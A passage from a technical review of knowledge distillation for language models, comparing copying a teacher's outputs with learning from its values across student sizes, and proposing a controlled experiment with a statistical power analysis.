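Trying every suggested token would take an enormous number of rollouts, so AOPD estimates the objective from the student's ordinary answers. The student writes four answers to a problem, and each receives a reward relative to the average of the others. If an answer did better than that average, training reinforces its tokens, especially those the teacher considers more probable than the student does, and discourages the teacher's alternatives. If it did worse, training does the opposite. AOPD uses the ratio of the two models' probabilities as a weight, capped at 4 so that rare tokens do not dominate.

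An example in the paper's appendix shows why a better teacher can make a student worse. With the free parameter set to 0.1, the student takes a difficult route 10% of the time and succeeds on it 10% of the time. Otherwise it takes a safe route and succeeds 90% of the time, so its overall success rate is 82%. The teacher succeeds 90% of the time on either route but takes the difficult one 90% of the time. Moving the student's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the teacher's lowers its overall success rate to 77%. If the student took the difficult route as often as the teacher without getting better at it, that rate would fall to 18%.

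The teacher's values do no harm in this example because the teacher does equally well on both routes, so its values favour neither. The student picks up the teacher's preference for the difficult route only by copying its outputs. If the teacher succeeded 95% of the time on the difficult route, its values would mislead the student too. The student's own values favour the safe route in both cases.

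Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives percent accuracy on two competition tests and on held-out problems from the training collection.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 40.1 | 56.6 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 22.3 | 51.4 | 71.8 |
| Reward plus distillation | 25.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
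| Forward KL on own text | 32.1 | 61.8 | 73.2 |
| Reverse KL on own text | 32.6 | 61.0 | 72.0 |
| AOPD | 35.0 | 65.1 | 78.4 |

AOPD used the correctness of the final answers, which plain distillation did not, so some of its lead may come from the extra information. The run that only added a reward to distillation had the same information and did much worse, which suggests that the weighting matters. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a lead of 2.4 points is less than one problem. Forward KL scored slightly higher than AOPD on a fourth mathematics test and on a programming test in several languages.

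The researchers also tested the effect of single tokens chosen by the teacher. In 512 of the student's answers, they found the position where teacher and student disagreed most, substituted the teacher's top-ranked token and let the student finish. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right one into a wrong one in 9.8%. They ran no control with another plausible token in the same position, so part of both figures may come from changing the token at all, whatever the replacement.

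Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured this more finely with students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They used rollouts to estimate how each token changed the student's chance of success, then compared the update that would help most with the update from distillation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the updates are unrelated, both students averaged below 0.06 on a reading test and a knowledge test. Agreement was higher on wrong answers than on right ones, which is consistent with ADPA's better results on flawed text.

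The most useful help depended on the student's size. Armandpour and colleagues also used a copy of the student as its teacher, after showing the copy a correct solution. Replacing that solution with a summary nearly doubled the agreement for the larger student but slightly lowered it for the smaller one, which seemed to need every step. Larger models were better teachers than the student's own copy only for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, and only on the reading test. The measurement took between 45,000 and 200,000 targeted rollouts per question, so it is practical only for diagnosis.

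For alignment, AOPD would need a reward model or judge to grade the student's finished answers. The teacher supplies outputs and the values come from elsewhere, so AOPD is not value distillation in the usual sense. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that a small enough step never lowers the student's expected reward, but the proof assumes that the probabilities at each state can change independently. In a small network, these probabilities depend on the same weights, so improving them at one state can make them worse at another.

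### When the second token cannot depend on the first

In the two-token example, the rewards were 2 for Ac, 0 for Ad and 1 for either answer that begins with B. If the student's probabilities are tied together in this way, so that it must use the same probability for c after A and B, it can no longer match the teacher, and the training objective determines the compromise.

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of c | Share of Ad (%) | Average reward | Reward minus KL |
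|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.607 | 0.881 after A, 0.5 after B | 7 | 1.46 | 1.240 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.607 | 0.731 | 16 | 1.28 | 1.147 |
| Student, reverse KL token by token | 0.607 | 0.771 | 14 | 1.33 | 1.151 |
| Student, full reverse KL | 0.637 | 0.781 | 14 | 1.36 | 1.153 |
| Student, reward with KL penalty | 0.637 | 0.781 | 14 | 1.36 | 1.153 |

Forward KL makes the student choose c as often as the teacher does on average, so it writes the worthless answer Ad more than twice as often as the teacher. Reverse KL penalizes Ad more heavily because the teacher rarely writes it. The student then chooses c more often, which does not make the answer worse after B and lets the student choose A more often too.

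The last two rows are identical because the earlier identity holds for every student, however limited. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove the same equivalence in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A student's inability to match its teacher is therefore not in itself a reason to distill values rather than outputs. With an optimal teacher, reverse KL on the outputs already leads to the same compromise as optimizing the teacher's reward. A researcher who compares forward-KL copying with value distillation could easily credit the values with a gain that comes from the direction of the KL.

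Forward KL leads to the same student here whether the training text comes from the teacher or the student. The usual token-by-token version of reverse KL recovers more than half of the gain in reward. It misses the rest because it does not adjust the choice between A and B to what the student can do next. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that the same shortcut can leave another restricted student with a reward of 1/3 instead of 2/5.

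The students differ by only 0.006 on the teacher's own objective, which subtracts the KL penalty. Most of the extra reward comes from moving further from the reference model. If only reward mattered, the restriction would not lower the best possible score, because a student that always writes Ac obeys it and earns 2.

The choice between forward and reverse KL often matters less in practice. Sabbaghi and colleagues say that the two perform about equally well, and their table supports this. Agrawal and colleagues even favour forward KL. They prove that a small reverse-KL step towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward, while a forward-KL step raises it under certain local assumptions.

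To see how reverse KL can fail, take three answers worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities here are invented.

| Answer's reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a small reverse-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.555 | 0.38 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so reverse KL pushes the student hard away from it. Much of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, which the student already gave quite often. A forward-KL step on whole answers would instead mix in a few of the teacher's answers, so the average would have to rise.

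This is consistent with the two-token example because the two address different questions. The example compares where training ends for a student that cannot match its teacher, while Agrawal and colleagues ask whether one training step helps a student that could. Their result also does not rule out harm from the usual form of forward KL, which trains token by token. The student learns to copy the teacher's opening and then has to finish it alone, which is how forward KL did harm on the difficult route. Their method, DistIL, avoids this by passing disagreement on later tokens back to earlier ones.

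### Capacity, training time and judgement

A student can fall short of its teacher because no setting of its weights would reproduce the teacher's behaviour, or because training stopped before it found the right setting. If the student only needs more training, it should perhaps follow the teacher's values, because it will eventually learn to finish the difficult openings and its own values would steer training away from them. If it can never learn to finish them, it should go by its own values.

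In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) offer a theory of the first limit for a very simple model, a linear classifier that learns from the teacher's probabilities. They prove that training closes only the part of the gap between student and teacher that the data reveal and the student can represent. If the teacher has weights of 3 and 4 on two features, and the student starts from zero and can use only the first feature, the student should end with a weight of 3.

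As stated, the formula seems too simple. Suppose two training examples have feature values (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.269. A student that sees only the first feature cannot tell them apart, so its best prediction for both is the average, 0.634, which gives that feature a weight of 0.55 instead of the teacher's 3. The student uses the feature it has to stand in for the one it lacks, just as the student in the two-token example used one probability of c for two situations, so it does not learn part of the teacher intact. If the theorem held exactly, there would be no compromise for the loss to influence.

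Their experiments separate capacity from training time better. They trained students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on solutions from larger models. For each mathematics problem, they used either the solution most probable under the student model or the least probable one. After one pass over the data, the probable solutions gave better results on nearly every test at every size. After five passes, the improbable solutions were ahead on nine of ten tests for the 8-billion-parameter student. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, they were still ahead on none, and on one large test they trailed by 13 points, the same gap as after the first pass. More training removed the larger student's difficulty with improbable solutions but not the smaller student's, although more than five passes might have helped it.

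A student may also be better at judging answers than at writing them. Training a reward model on preference pairs and then using reinforcement learning usually works better than training directly on the pairs, as DPO does. Swamy and colleagues ask why, since the reward model can only lose information from the pairs and the text the language model writes during training adds none. They prove that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the language model can express the same rewards and training is exact. If training uses a reference model, the proof also requires that the language model can represent the best policy, which a small student may not be able to do.

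They then tested several explanations for the difference in practice by training Pythia language models to summarise posts. The best-supported explanation was that judging is often simpler than writing, so the pairs may be enough to learn a good judge but not to learn a good writer directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among the policies that some simple judge would rate best, which is a much smaller set than all policies.

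If this carries over to distillation, a developer could train a small judge on the teacher's verdicts and use its grades to train the student by reinforcement learning, as Zhou and colleagues did. The judge would grade answers the student had finished itself, so the teacher's skill at finishing answers would not distort the grades. But even a good judge would not help a student that never writes a good answer, because reinforcement learning would have nothing to reinforce.

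### Results by student size

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the largest study of the capacity gap, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to predict web text. Better teachers helped a given student up to a point, but still better ones made the student worse. The teacher's size mattered only because it affected how well the teacher predicted text. The researchers conclude that the gap lies in what the student can represent and how well it can optimise, and that a difference in size is a special case. Song and Zheng add that training the student for longer changes which teacher is best. On this evidence, a fixed rule such as "no more than ten times the student's size" would be a poor guide to choosing a teacher.

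*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how much of a teacher's mathematical ability students of different sizes acquire through on-policy distillation. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, either answering directly or reasoning at length first. The table gives each student's accuracy as a share of the teacher's, averaged over three tests.

| Student | Direct answers (%) | Long reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
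| 4B | 92 | 76 |
| 1.7B | 74 | 46 |
| 0.6B | 55 | 34 |

Across all 27 combinations of student, training setup and test, the distilled student's success rate on a single attempt was also no higher than the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation.

The students that reasoned at length also largely lost the ability to stop, and the smallest lost the most. Where a student ended its reasoning, the teacher usually also gave stopping a high probability. In answers that ran on to the length limit, the teacher's probability of stopping typically stayed below about one in ten million throughout. Distillation therefore kept the stops that came after a right answer and removed many of the others. Before training, the four-billion-parameter student was right about half the times it stopped, but the smallest was right only 4% of the time, so the smallest had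 few correct stops to keep. Many of its unfinished answers contained the correct value early on, but it kept writing.

Teacher probabilities could not fix the student's failure to stop, because they did not favor stopping where the student needed to. A score based on the student's own results could have fixed it, since an answer that never ends gets no credit. The problem may be rarer in ordinary conversation, where answers are short. None of the students that answered directly lost the ability to stop.

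A capacity gap does not always mean a developer should choose a weaker teacher. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated earlier experiments in which students learned from teachers' written solutions to mathematics problems. They added the student before distillation as a baseline, which the earlier work had left out. Most distilled students performed worse than that baseline, so the earlier comparisons had mostly shown which teacher reduced the student's performance less.

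They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers were far ahead of students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation helped consistently on 11 tasks, and on eight of those the smallest students showed signs of learning better from the smaller teacher. When the choice was between a teacher with short solutions and one with long solutions, such signs appeared on only two of ten tasks. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better. The gap therefore has an effect, but it is often smaller than the benefit of a stronger teacher. That benefit came mainly from having more correct solutions to learn from, because a stronger teacher solves more problems. Preference data have no correct solutions to count, so the benefit may not carry over.

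All of these results by size concern reasoning or predicting web text. For preferences, we have only the small comparisons from the work on ADPA, TVKD and PAD. If values help because students have limited capacity, their advantage should grow as students shrink. On MT-Bench, however, neither ADPA's lead over copying nor TVKD's lead over DPO was largest for the 500-million-parameter students. Removing ADPA's reference model did hurt smaller students more in direct comparisons, as predicted, but the smaller and larger students also came from different model families.

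## Experiments that would separate the two effects

TVKD and ADPA beat output distillation in several published comparisons, but each comparison changes more than the training signal. The table shows how four methods differ, assuming 7,000 prompts and 300-token answers. The anchor is what keeps the student from drifting too far during training.

| Method | Signal | Text | Anchor | Teacher-size models | Teacher tokens |
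|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Teacher's text | Teacher's answers | None | 1 | 2.1 million written |
| DCKD | Teacher's probabilities | Dataset pairs | Preferred answers | 1 | 4.2 million read |
| TVKD | Labels and one offset per pair | Dataset pairs | Unclear | 1 | 4.2 million read |
| ADPA | Log-ratios | Student's answers | Preferred answers | 2 | 4.2 million read |

If ADPA beats DCKD, the cause could be the log-ratios, the student's own text, or the second teacher-size model. ADPA also requires the student to generate 2.1 million tokens before training starts, which DCKD does not.

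The standard methods mix these factors too. Yang and colleagues describe ordinary distillation as giving detailed feedback on text the student didn't write, and reinforcement learning as often giving a single reward for a whole answer by the student, so comparing the two changes both the text and the level of detail. Cui and colleagues divide on-policy distillation more cleanly, with the student's text determining where the teacher gives its probabilities and the teacher determining what those probabilities are.

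Training every method on the same text can also distort a method. DPKD, another distillation method, normally treats the teacher's answers as preferred and the student's as rejected. Gao et al. and Kwon et al. both trained it on the dataset's pairs instead, so DPKD's low scores there are weak evidence about the original version.

Gao and colleagues varied the text and the form of the score in separate ablations, so their results cannot show whether the best form depends on the text. Their PPO students also had a KL penalty towards the student's starting model, which ADPA lacks, so the two methods differed in this penalty as well as in the form of the reward. Two experiments from 2024 hold more of these factors constant.

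### Chess moves or chess values

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess by learning from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. They took positions from games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning from each position and after each legal move. Networks with the same nine-million-parameter design then learned one of three targets:

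- State values: the network predicts the chance of winning from a position. To choose a move, it scores the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- Action values: the network predicts the chance of winning after a given move, and picks the move with the highest score.
- Best moves: the network predicts which move Stockfish rates highest, and plays the move it considers most probable. This is the chess counterpart of SeqKD.

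With data from one million games, the action-value student clearly performed best. But a position has about 29 legal moves on average, so that student had 1.6 billion labels, while the others had about 55 million. Ruoss and colleagues therefore retrained all three with 40 million labels each. The Elo columns show playing strength relative to the student that learned best moves, with uncertainties of 22 to 31 points.

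| Target | Puzzles solved, same games (%) | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3 | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5 | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 65.7 | 0 | 0 |

With equal data, the two value students were equally strong, so the action-value student's earlier advantage came from having more labels. Both were still about 250 Elo points stronger than the student trained on best moves, which corresponds to scoring slightly more than 80% in games against it.

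However, a best-move label leaves out how good the other moves were. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the full distribution of moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this. The experiment therefore compares values with the least informative kind of output, and does not show how well copying a teacher's probabilities would work.

Results from two other chess programs suggest that some of the gap might remain. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero each have a policy network, which learns how often the program's search chose each move, and a value network. When Ruoss and colleagues tested these networks without search, AlphaZero's value network was 215 Elo points stronger than its policy network, and Leela's was 126 points stronger. But the value network scores the result of every legal move, so it looks one move ahead. AlphaZero took 127 milliseconds per move with its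 value network and 4.5 milliseconds with its policy network. The value students in the main experiment also scored every legal move. TVKD and ADPA students don't score the result of every possible token when they write, because they learn to choose tokens directly.

For the same number of labels, the teacher also needed far more computing to find best moves than to estimate values. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each value, so 40 million values took about 23 days of computing. To find the best move, Ruoss and colleagues had it evaluate every legal move, which comes to about 670 days for 40 million positions. The student that learned best moves still did worse, even though its labels took 29 times as much computing.

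The comparison of the three targets used only one network size, so it does not show whether values help small students more. Later work has used the setup for other questions. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that the form of the loss matters. With smoothed labels for action values, a large network matched AlphaZero on chess puzzles, even though AlphaZero used search. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) used the three targets as baselines for a new method, with at most 100,000 games.

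*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) is closer to the problem of a student that cannot finish what its teacher would start. It estimates the value of a chess position both if a human player continues as usual and if Stockfish takes over. An experiment with language models could make the same distinction by letting either the student or the teacher finish an answer.

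### Demonstrations or judgements

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether a strong model is more useful for writing answers or for judging them. Both conditions used the same collection of prompts. In one, GPT-4 wrote answers and the student trained on them, as in SeqKD. In the other, the student first trained on demonstrations for 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 then chose the better of two answers to each of the remaining prompts, and the student trained on those choices with DPO.

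Earlier work usually took demonstrations from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, and judgements from GPT-4. With that combination, training on the judgements raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 points for most students. But students trained only on GPT-4's answers did as well or better with every base model. When GPT-4 also supplied the demonstrations, its judgements added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

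The apparent benefit of judgements therefore came largely from using a better teacher for the judgements than for the demonstrations. The amount of text was not the cause, since a seven-billion-parameter Llama student trained on all the demonstrations did barely better than one trained on a tenth of them.

The comparison still has flaws. Each pair contained one answer from the student and one from the model that wrote the demonstrations, because this worked better than using two student answers. So when GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the pairs, the student that learned from judgements also saw GPT-4's text. Sharma and colleagues also tried three learning rates for the demonstrations but only one for DPO, which may have put learning from judgements at a disadvantage. A choice between two answers is also a much cruder signal than a value for each token.

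They explain the result with a simulation with 100 possible answers. The teacher usually gives answers around the 80th percentile, and the student starts around the 40th. Copying moves the student close to the teacher's level. From judgements, the student learns only which of its own answers are better, and it hardly ever gives an excellent one. It could surpass the teacher this way only if some of its answers were already better than the teacher's usual ones.

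This suggests that judgements should become more useful as students get larger, whereas the usual argument for values implies that they help most when the student is small.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a Llama student and a Mistral student on each other's preference pairs. The Llama student scored 45.0% with pairs built from its own answers and 47.6% with pairs built from Mistral's. The Mistral student scored 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Both differences are 2.6 points, about one standard error, while the two base models differed by more than 20 points. An experiment on student size should therefore take all its students from one model family.

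*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) combines the two kinds of signal by adding a reward to KL matching. The ideal student then has the teacher's probabilities, reweighted towards answers with higher reward. This may work better than either signal alone, but a gain would not show which signal caused it.

### Building the experiment

An experiment on preference distillation could combine the strengths of both studies:

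1. Choose a known scoring function to stand in for the true preference. It could be a large reward model, or a program that checks whether an answer follows instructions. The researchers use it to label preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, and later to grade every student.
2. Train an eight-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and save it as the reference model. Then train it with DPO on the labelled pairs to produce the teacher.
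3. Take students with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters from the teacher's model family and give them the same instruction training. The largest has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher exactly.
4. Train each student with one signal, one source of text and one anchor, and cover all the combinations.
5. Give each combination the same number of teacher queries, student updates and trial settings.
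6. Repeat the training with several random seeds and grade the students on new prompts.

With a known scoring function, the researchers can measure the teacher's errors before training any students by checking how well its log-ratios rank answers by their true scores. If the ranking is poor, a student's failure to learn anything useful from the log-ratios would be evidence about the teacher, not about value distillation.

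The five signals would be as follows:

| Signal | What the student receives |
|---|---|
| Text | One token sampled from the teacher at each position |
| Token probabilities | The teacher's whole distribution at each position |
| State-value offset | The difference between the teacher's values for two finished answers |
| Advantage | The log-ratio of every possible token at each position |
| Whole-answer reward | The sum of the log-ratios of the tokens in the answer |

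Sampling one teacher token at each position provides the text signal on any text, including the student's own. On the teacher's answers, this is ordinary SeqKD. The token probabilities need both a forward KL and a reverse KL version, because otherwise the KL direction would change along with the signal. For the whole-answer reward, the student can use Fisch and colleagues' loss to match the difference in reward between two answers.

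The text would come from the dataset, the teacher or the current student, always with two answers per prompt. The anchor would be the teacher's reference model or the student's starting point. The anchor is the reference model in the loss for the offset and the whole-answer reward, and the model in the KL penalty for advantages.

Copying can also use the student's starting point as an anchor. Researchers can multiply the student's starting probabilities by the teacher's probability ratios, rescale the results so they sum to one, and train the student to copy them. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds its targets from ratios this way.

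The loss for offsets needs a label for each pair, while the other signals need no labels. In the main experiment, these labels should come from the teacher's log-ratios, so that no student gets information from the scoring function that the others lack. Separate runs with the true labels can test TVKD as Kwon and colleagues designed it.

Including both KL directions, there are 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. With four student sizes and five seeds, that makes 720 training runs. A first stage could use only the student's own text, one anchor, and the smallest and largest students, which would take 60 runs.

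### Equal budgets

A teacher query can be defined as one teacher-size model reading one token. If the teacher's reference model is the anchor, copying takes one query per token and computing advantages takes two. Giving the copying students twice as many answers per batch then keeps both the queries and the number of updates equal. Results with equal numbers of answers would also be useful, since many developers have more computing power than prompts.

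The number of scores per token matters as well. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes three versions of on-policy distillation, which compare the student and teacher on the whole vocabulary, on the student's most likely tokens, or on a single sampled token. All three can use the same teacher query. If advantages covered the whole vocabulary and copying used only a sampled token, the extra scores could explain any better result from the first method, so both should use the whole vocabulary.

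Each combination should get the same number of tuning trials, because a method tried with 36 settings has more chances of a lucky result than one tried with three. The prompts used to choose settings should not appear in the final test.

### Combinations that should tie

Learning from advantages with an equally weighted KL penalty towards the teacher's reference model is the same training procedure as copying by reverse KL, on any text and with any teacher. If their results differ by more than rounding, there would have to be a programming error. The advantage runs in the main experiment should give the log-ratios more weight than the penalty so that they don't duplicate the reverse-KL runs.

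ADPA has no such penalty. Adding one with an adjustable weight c gives a direct path between the two methods:

L = L_SFT − γ × (average log-ratio) + c × KL(student ‖ π_ref)

With c = γ, the student copies the teacher by reverse KL and also trains on the preferred answers. With c = γ/2, it extrapolates past the teacher with λ = 2. With c = 0, the method is ADPA. Gao and colleagues have published their code, so a researcher could test four or five values of c with little effort. If the best student had c = γ, ADPA's log-ratios would offer no benefit over copying the teacher by reverse KL. If the best value were lower, the benefit would come from extrapolating past the teacher.

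Other ties hold only under certain conditions:

| Should tie | Condition | Likely reason for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled teacher tokens and forward KL | Enough text | Sampling noise |
| Reverse KL as a loss and as a reward in reinforcement learning | One update per batch of fresh text | Outdated rewards |
| Reverse KL from the teacher and training on the true score | Optimal teacher, same penalty, full objective | Errors in the teacher |
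| The two anchors | Student starts as a copy of the teacher's reference model | Programming error |

*OPD+* (2026) explains why the second tie needs fresh text. The two methods produce the same average update for the student that wrote the text. After that update, the loss uses the student's new probabilities, while the reward still uses the old ones.

The third tie is the most informative, because it measures what the student loses by learning from an imperfect teacher instead of the true preference. But the speed of learning can differ even if the teacher is perfect. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) shows that for an optimal teacher and a student that starts from the reference model, the first distillation update has the same direction as the update from the reward but can differ in size. In the paper's experiments, distillation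 updates were about 60% as large as those from reinforcement learning. With equal learning rates, one student could therefore lead early on only because its updates were larger.

### Controls for the teacher's values

TVKD needs its own controls, since its offsets change how much each pair counts even if they contain no information about quality. These runs should use the true labels and the same β, reference model and number of updates. The only difference should be the offsets:

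| Offsets | Question for the comparison with real offsets |
|---|---|
| Zero for every pair | Does the teacher help at all? |
| Real offsets, shuffled between pairs | Does it matter which pair gets which offset? |
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | Does any variation of this size help? |
| Values from the teacher before preference training | Does the teacher's preference training matter? |

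Shuffling the offsets is the most important control. It keeps every offset but breaks its link to the answers. Suppose half the offsets are +1.05 and half are −1.05. At the start of training, the pairs then have weights of 0.74 and 0.26, which average to the 0.50 of plain DPO. The student learns at the same overall speed as under plain DPO, so the offsets can help only by changing which pairs get more weight.

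Real offsets might beat shuffled ones only because they reflect the length of the answers. A second shuffle, only among pairs with similar differences in length, would test this. Another experiment could use the true difference in score as the offset, to see how much a perfect teacher could add. If even those offsets barely improved on DPO, there would be little reason to look for better ways of estimating the teacher's values.

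Researchers can run a similar test on ADPA by randomly reassigning the sets of log-ratios among the positions of each answer. The student then gets the same scores in the wrong places, and it should do much worse if the advantages identify good and bad tokens.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected result | Effect of a smaller student |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own text causes the gain | Every signal works better on that text, and the signals differ little | Larger gain |
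| The direction of the KL causes it | Reverse KL beats forward KL and nearly matches advantages | Larger gap between directions |
| Going beyond the teacher causes it | Advantages win only with extra weight on the log-ratios | No clear change |
| Removing the teacher's habits causes it | The student's starting point is the better anchor for every signal | Smaller gain, because the student needs more of the teacher's general competence |
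| Values help a limited student choose its errors | Whole-answer rewards beat token-by-token copying, and real offsets beat shuffled ones | Larger gain, with none for the student of the teacher's size |
| Students need good answers to learn from judgements | Whole-answer rewards help only students that sometimes outdo the teacher | Smaller gain |
| Offsets only vary the weights of pairs | Shuffled and random offsets work as well as real ones | No clear change |

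Two of these explanations predict opposite effects of size on whole-answer rewards, and the effects could cancel. To separate them, researchers can have each student write 16 answers to a prompt before training and check how often the best one scores higher than the teacher's typical answer. If whole-answer rewards fail only where this is rare, the likely cause is that the student writes too few good answers.

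The table assumes that the teacher's values are useful to the student, but they may not be if the student cannot finish the answers its teacher would start. One way to test this is to add a signal from the student's own advantages, which Sabbaghi and colleagues use to weight the teacher's suggestions. If small students did better with their own values than with the teacher's, and large ones did equally well with both, the likely reason would be that the teacher can finish difficult answers that small students cannot. This comparison needs the scoring function to grade the student's answers during training, so the fair baseline is a student that gets the same grades as ordinary rewards.

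If the student that is as large as the teacher starts with the same weights as the teacher's reference model, it may pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to them, as in the experiment on subliminal learning. A separately pre-trained model of the same size would avoid this, but it might not belong to the same family.

### Measures of success

The main measure should be the average true score on new prompts, including some unlike the training prompts to test generalisation. The researchers should also report the score minus the KL penalty, since a student can often raise its score just by moving further from the reference model.

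Several other measures would help explain the result. The student's KL divergence from the teacher shows how well it copied the teacher. The share of very bad answers shows whether the student avoided the serious errors that values are supposed to prevent. Answer length, repetition and the share of answers cut off at the length limit would reveal students that exploit the teacher's scores. The researchers should also measure refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, before and after unrelated further training.

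A known scoring function has limits, because a student could learn to exploit a reward model that nobody intended as a complete description of good answers. People should therefore directly compare the answers of the few most important students.

### How many prompts and training runs

With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error of the win rate between two equally good models is √(0.5 × 0.5/805), or about 1.8 percentage points. TVKD's win rates against ADPA were 52.2% and 54.9%. The first is about 1.2 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. The second is about 2.8 standard errors above 50%, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it.

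These standard errors account only for the choice of prompts, not for how much students vary between training runs of the same method or for the benefit of picking the best of many settings.

To detect a true win rate p with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, an experiment needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/(p − 0.5)²

| True win rate (%) | Prompts needed |
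|---|---|
| 51 | 19,600 |
| 52 | 4,900 |
| 55 | 780 |

AlpacaEval is therefore large enough to detect a five-point lead but not a two-point one. If each student is compared with a third model instead of with the other student, the difference between their win rates is noisier, and detecting a two-point difference takes about 9,800 prompts. Using the same prompts for both students can reduce that number.

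Measuring the effect of student size also takes more data, because it requires comparing a value method's lead over copying at two sizes. Suppose the value method wins 54% of its comparisons with copying among small students and 52% among large ones. Detecting that two-point difference takes about 9,800 prompts for each size. A known scoring function would make this many prompts affordable, because grading would not require a commercial judge.

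More prompts cannot make up for too few training runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the win rate between two methods varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per method and 4,900 prompts, the chance of detecting a two-point lead is about 22%. It rises to about 53% with five runs per method, and to about 82% with ten runs per method and 9,800 prompts. Researchers could use the first 60 runs to estimate how much results vary between seeds, then choose the number of runs for the full experiment.

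Testing 36 combinations at four sizes will also produce some significant results by chance, because at the 5% level, on average one in 20 comparisons between equally good methods gives a false positive. The researchers should name their main comparisons in advance, such as real against shuffled offsets, and treat the rest as suggestions for later experiments.

The predicted ties need a different test, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. The researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference would count as a tie, for example less than two points either way, and check that the whole 90% confidence interval falls within those limits. If two methods are exactly equal, an 80% chance of passing this test requires about 5,350 prompts, before allowing for variation between training runs.
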